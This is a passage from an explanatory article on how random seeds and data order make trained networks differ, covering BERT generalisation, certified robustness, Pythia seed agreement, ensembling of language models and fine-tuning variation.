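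In this case, the regions of weight space do correspond to behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues found essentially the same two groups whether they sorted the 100 models by the barriers between them or by how they handle such sentences. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) also reports curved paths connecting the groups, along which the error on ordinary questions stays nearly constant while performance on the rearranged sentences gets much worse.

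The same effect is milder in Jordan's ImageNet networks. The standard deviation across runs of accuracy on the underlying distribution was 0.071 points for newly collected photographs of the same kind and 0.257 for sketches. Runs that did well on sketches were no more likely to do well on photographs of objects in unusual settings, so the seed did not make some networks better at unfamiliar images in general.

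### Certified robustness

Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how far their decision boundaries lie from the data. A network is certifiably robust at an image if one can prove that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the predicted class. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and tried to certify each network on the same 100 images.

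Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across networks. At ε = 0.007, the share of certified images averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If each certification were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation would be only about 5 points. Networks with more certified images among the first 50 also tended to have more among the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97 at every ε tested. Jordan found almost no correlation for accuracy.

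Several details make the contrast look larger than it is. Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, which by itself keeps the accuracies close together and lets the length of training vary. They also gave the proof software five minutes per image, so an image can fail certification even when no harmful change exists. The average share of certified images falls from 81.6 per cent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, so around these values a difference of roughly 15 per cent in the distance a network can tolerate is enough to produce a spread of this size.

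On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Most of these values are not much larger than coin flips would give, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31. The extreme figure therefore comes from only one dataset, one small architecture and ten seeds, though on both tasks robustness varied far more than accuracy.

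### What training pins down

When training is stable, image classifiers from different runs have average accuracies within a few hundredths of a percentage point of each other on familiar kinds of input, and they give the same answers to clear cases. Similarly, all 100 BERT models answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary questions correctly. Many borderline answers differ between runs. Networks from different runs can also differ in which rule they apply to unfamiliar inputs and in how large a disturbance their answers can withstand, because ordinary training examples may not distinguish between the alternatives.

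An engineer who needs one of these properties must measure it directly or change the recipe to favour it. Choosing among seeds can help if the property carries over to new inputs, as certified robustness did for the digits. Choosing by ordinary test accuracy would not have found the BERT models that correctly identified who visited whom.

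## Language models: which regime they are in and how far runs agree

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over the text. Pretraining usually makes one pass, or a few, over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, or post-training, then adapts the model with much smaller datasets. The same network can be heavily under-parameterised during pretraining and over-parameterised during fine-tuning. When text is scarce, developers may instead pretrain with many passes over the same data, and the network can then be either under- or over-parameterised.

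### 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens

Pythia is a family of open language models for research on training. Its 410-million-parameter model was trained for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens, or 730 per parameter.

According to the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Many developers use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the ratio in current practice at up to about 2,000. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

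This ratio has no obvious threshold because it leaves out how much a parameter can store and how much there is to store in a token. Measuring both in bits gives a threshold. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured with random tokens, the 410-million-parameter model can store about 1.5 billion bits. To reach zero loss, it would have to store everything about its training text that cannot be predicted from a good general knowledge of language. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their losses and extrapolated them to unlimited data and computation, which gave limits between 1.89 and 1.96. Dividing the lower limit by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 2.7 bits per token, so the training text contains about 820 billion bits of unpredictable detail, some 550 times what the model can store. The model has room for the details of about 540 million tokens, less than 0.2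 per cent of the text.

By this estimate, the threshold lies near 1.3 tokens per parameter.

| Model and data | Tokens per parameter | Unpredictable detail divided by capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 15 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 730 | 550 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 1,400 |
| 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The figures are rough, because the capacity comes from much smaller models and the bits per token from a different body of text. Even a tenfold error would leave the models in the first three rows under-parameterised, but a twofold error could move the one in the last row to the threshold.

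Experiments on real text support the estimate. When Morris and colleagues trained models on text without duplicates, the test loss showed double descent. It got worse as the dataset approached the model's estimated capacity in bits, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded roughly that size. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Models trained on enough text did this hardly more often for training sequences than for unseen ones. Such a model has stored almost nothing specific about an average sequence, though it may still memorise passages that recur many times.

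### Why text has irreducible uncertainty

The words "she ordered a" can be followed by "coffee", "taxi" or "review", and even someone who knew English perfectly could not be sure which one a particular writer chose. The best possible prediction is the true distribution over continuations, and its average loss is the entropy of text. Kim and colleagues suggest that their loss curves may be approaching this entropy. A loss of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15 per cent for the correct token.

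This uncertainty sets a lower limit on the loss on new text. The training loss can go lower, because most long passages occur only once in the training data, and a large enough model could memorise the single continuation of each. Conflicting continuations, which occur mainly after short openings, keep the lowest possible training loss only slightly above zero. Pythia's training loss stays high mainly because the model lacks the capacity to memorise more.

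Irreducible uncertainty does not itself make runs disagree. The expected loss on new text equals the entropy plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. If two runs both reached a loss equal to the entropy, they would give the same probabilities in every context that occurs in text. Runs with a loss close to the entropy must also be close to each other. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If two runs each have a loss 0.02 above the entropy, their probabilities are on average within 10 percentage points of the true ones, and so within 20 points of each other. At 1.6 above the entropy, the inequality gives no useful limit.

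### Four phases of agreement

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. The seed changed both the initial weights and the batches of text. At many points in training, they calculated the KL divergence between pairs of runs, averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. All sizes went through the same four phases.

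| Phase | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | What happens to the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | All tokens stay about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 540 million | All runs learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Runs start to use context, in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | 300 billion | Larger models grow slowly more alike |

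The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs all moved closer to the true distribution but further from one another. The fourth phase began around when the models formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the learning rate also stopped rising at around step 2,000.

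In the fourth phase, runs of larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

Agreement between runs varied widely by token. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of", but much less on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. In a sample of tokens from the held-out text, the divergence was 0.06 where the next token was the "'t" of a word like "don't", about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking, and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY". Function words are common, but frequency and part of speech each still mattered in a regression that included both.

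The Pythia models went through broadly the same phases when choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair as when predicting the next token. Runs of BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but the saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

### Why too few parameters do not give one answer

Training runs of the smallest Pythia models agree with each other least, even though these models have the most data per parameter. All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model. We would expect the smallest models to agree most if they behaved like linear regression with full-rank data, which has exactly one best fit when there are fewer parameters than data points.

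The rule fails because the loss is not convex, so a network that is too small for its task can settle on any of several compromises, as students narrower than their teacher did. A small language model may similarly have room for only some of the rare facts and phrases in its training text. Suppose it can store 1,000 of 10,000 equally common facts. Any selection of 1,000 gives the same loss, but two runs with independent selections would share only about 100 facts. This would explain why runs agree on common tokens, which every run would learn, and differ on rare ones.

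Unfinished training could produce the same pattern. Rare tokens contribute to few updates, so the model learns them slowly. In linear regression, the starting weights matter longest in the directions that are learned slowly. Longer training would then make the runs more alike, but it would not if they had converged to different compromises. Both explanations may be partly right.

Runs of larger models should also agree more, because each run gets closer to the true distribution, which is the same for all of them, and because the effects of individual random weights average out more completely in a wider network.

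### Answers and benchmark scores

The Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared come mostly from *PolyPythias* (2025), for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of the five sizes. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions, mainly about school science, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four options and each run picks each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

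The models could barely answer the questions at step 1,000, so the early peak does not reflect shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues think the models all began with the same wrong answers.

Kappa between each run and its own final state kept rising from step 10,000 until the end of training, so each run was settling on its answers while different runs came no closer together. This favours the explanation that runs disagree because they reach different compromises, rather than because training is unfinished. However, the learning rate was also falling, which makes any run's answers settle. The flat kappa between runs can be consistent with the slow reconvergence of the larger models, because small changes in probability often leave the top answer the same.

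Average accuracy was much more stable. It differed clearly from that of other runs of the same size in only two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models. In those two, training loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. Statistics of their weights, such as size and spread, departed from those of the normal runs long before the accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably from these statistics, and stopping a bad run that late would save little training. One of the two unstable runs was also among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used for the largest size, so stable runs of that size may agree better than those five did.

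Variation between seeds matters when researchers compare designs. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the seed moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Researchers often report gains of about 2 per cent for new architectures at this scale, so they cannot tell from a single run of each design which one is better. Allen-Zhu therefore switched to artificial tasks.

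Averaging over many benchmarks hides some of the variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The average scores across tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The effect of an extra training stage on the grammar score ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that the stage helped or that it did harm, depending on the seed.

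### Scarce text and repeated passes

Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which computation is plentiful but text is not. They trained their main model, which had 300 million parameters, on 200 million tokens of web text. Its capacity is about twice the unpredictable detail in the text, so it is over-parameterised by the estimate above, though not by much.

A network in this position could memorise much of its data, which would harm its predictions on new text. With too many passes over the data, the training loss kept falling but the loss on new text rose. The best single model was trained for 16 passes with a weight decay of 1.6, 16 times the usual value, and reached a loss of 3.57 on new text. For larger models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. When weight decay was tuned at each size, larger models always did better, and no double-descent peak appeared.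 These models therefore have enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly, but their training recipe is chosen to prevent it.

To find out which random choices mattered, Kim and colleagues trained five models for each of three settings.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

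If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone produces nearly the full variation, as Summers and Dinneen found for image classifiers. With only five runs, each of the three measured standard deviations is uncertain by about a third, so their order means little.

The runs learned quite different functions, although the standard deviation of their losses was only 0.008, compared with a loss of 3.57. Averaging the predictions of eight models lowered the loss to 3.32, an improvement about 30 times the standard deviation. Averaging would not have lowered the loss if the models had been identical.

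The gain from averaging measures the disagreement exactly. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. With this method,

loss of the average = average loss − average KL divergence from the averaged prediction to each model's prediction.

Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and another gives them 20 and 80. The average loss of the two models is 0.92, whichever token is correct. The averaged prediction is 50 per cent for each token, with a loss of 0.69. The difference, 0.22, is also the KL divergence from the averaged prediction to either model's prediction.

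The eight models used settings that suited averaging, with twice as many passes and half the weight decay. A single model trained this way should be no better than the tuned one, so the average divergence within the group was probably at least 0.25. Each model overfitted more, but the errors differed between runs and partly cancelled when averaged.

Averaging also did better than making one model larger. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with their tuned recipe, an infinitely large single model would reach a loss of 3.43. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models gives a lower loss than that, and they estimate that the loss would approach 3.27 as more models of this size are averaged. Vyas and colleagues found that a single larger model did better than averaging, but their networks saw mostly fresh data instead of a small dataset many times.

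Kim and colleagues borrow an explanation from earlier work on image classifiers. Data may contain several features that each help with a prediction, and a single run tends to learn only some of them. Separate runs learn different ones by chance, so their average can use more of them. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one network, which improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. The benefit of averaging therefore seems to depend on training the models separately.

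Either source of randomness alone gave most of the benefit, with data order giving slightly more. Kim and colleagues also retained 83 per cent of the improvement in a single new 300-million-parameter model, which reached 3.36. They trained it on a mixture of the original data and text generated by the eight models.

### Fine-tuning starts from one pretraining run

Fine-tuning data usually contain far less information than a model can store. Two thousand examples with yes-or-no labels carry at most 2,000 bits, while a 410-million-parameter model can store 1.5 billion. At 2.7 bits per token, even 100 million tokens of written answers contain about 270 million bits. Fine-tuning is therefore normally over-parameterised, and many functions fit the data equally well.

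Fine-tuning starts from a trained model instead of random weights. In over-parameterised linear regression, training leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, two runs from the same pretrained model should agree more than two runs from different pretrained models, especially on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds, fine-tuned each model five times per task, and counted how often pairs of models gave the same answer.

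| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI, ordinary sentence pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| Misleading pairs, where the first sentence does not imply the second | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The pretraining run made the most difference on the misleading pairs, which resemble the ones on which McCoy and colleagues found large differences between fine-tuned BERT models. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Models from the same pretraining run still disagreed on 11.7 per cent of these pairs, because fine-tuning is also random.

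The pretraining seed also affected gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues ran fine-tuning 25 times from each of two pretrained models, and the two sets of runs averaged 0.37 and 0.57 on a measure of this bias. Variation between fine-tuning runs alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Studies of more recent kinds of model give similar results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models with a billion parameters, the pattern of which requests a model refuses correlates at 0.98 between post-training runs from the same pretrained model, but at 0.81 between separate pretraining runs on the same data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of a document. A pretrained model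 and its instruction-following version agreed at 0.97, while Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.82. The Pythia comparison used longer documents, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Weight averaging provides further evidence that fine-tuning stays close to its starting point. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separate pretraining runs, the result did little better than guessing on benchmarks. They then continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text in several runs from the same released weights. Averaging the weights of those runs worked slightly better than averaging their predictions. This suggests the runs stayed within one low-error region, like the branched image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues.

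But they had not learned the same function, since averaging the predictions of eight of them raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 35.8 to 40.6 per cent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also found differences between runs that fine-tuned one model on the same instructions with three seeds. Scores for some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, while scores on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less.

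### Tests at frontier scale

None of these results comes from a frontier model. The largest models pretrained repeatedly are ten 7-billion-parameter models in the style of Llama 2, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, according to van der Wal and colleagues. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens, about a seventieth as much text as Llama 3 8B. The four phases and the kappa of 0.5 come from models with at most 410 million parameters, and the gains from averaging pretraining runs from models with at most 1.4 billion. The studies also omit the reinforcement learning that developers now use after pretraining, which could add further variation.

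The trend with size suggests that two frontier pretraining runs would agree more closely than two small ones on ordinary text. It is a weaker guide to rare facts and unfamiliar situations. A larger model learns more of the rare material in its training text, but it still only partly learns the rarest material, and runs may differ there just as small models differ on rarer words. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the internal representations of small and large Pythia models developed along very similar paths, which supports extrapolating from small models. But the two failed runs occurred at the largest size they trained, and could not have been predicted from comparisons at the smaller sizes.
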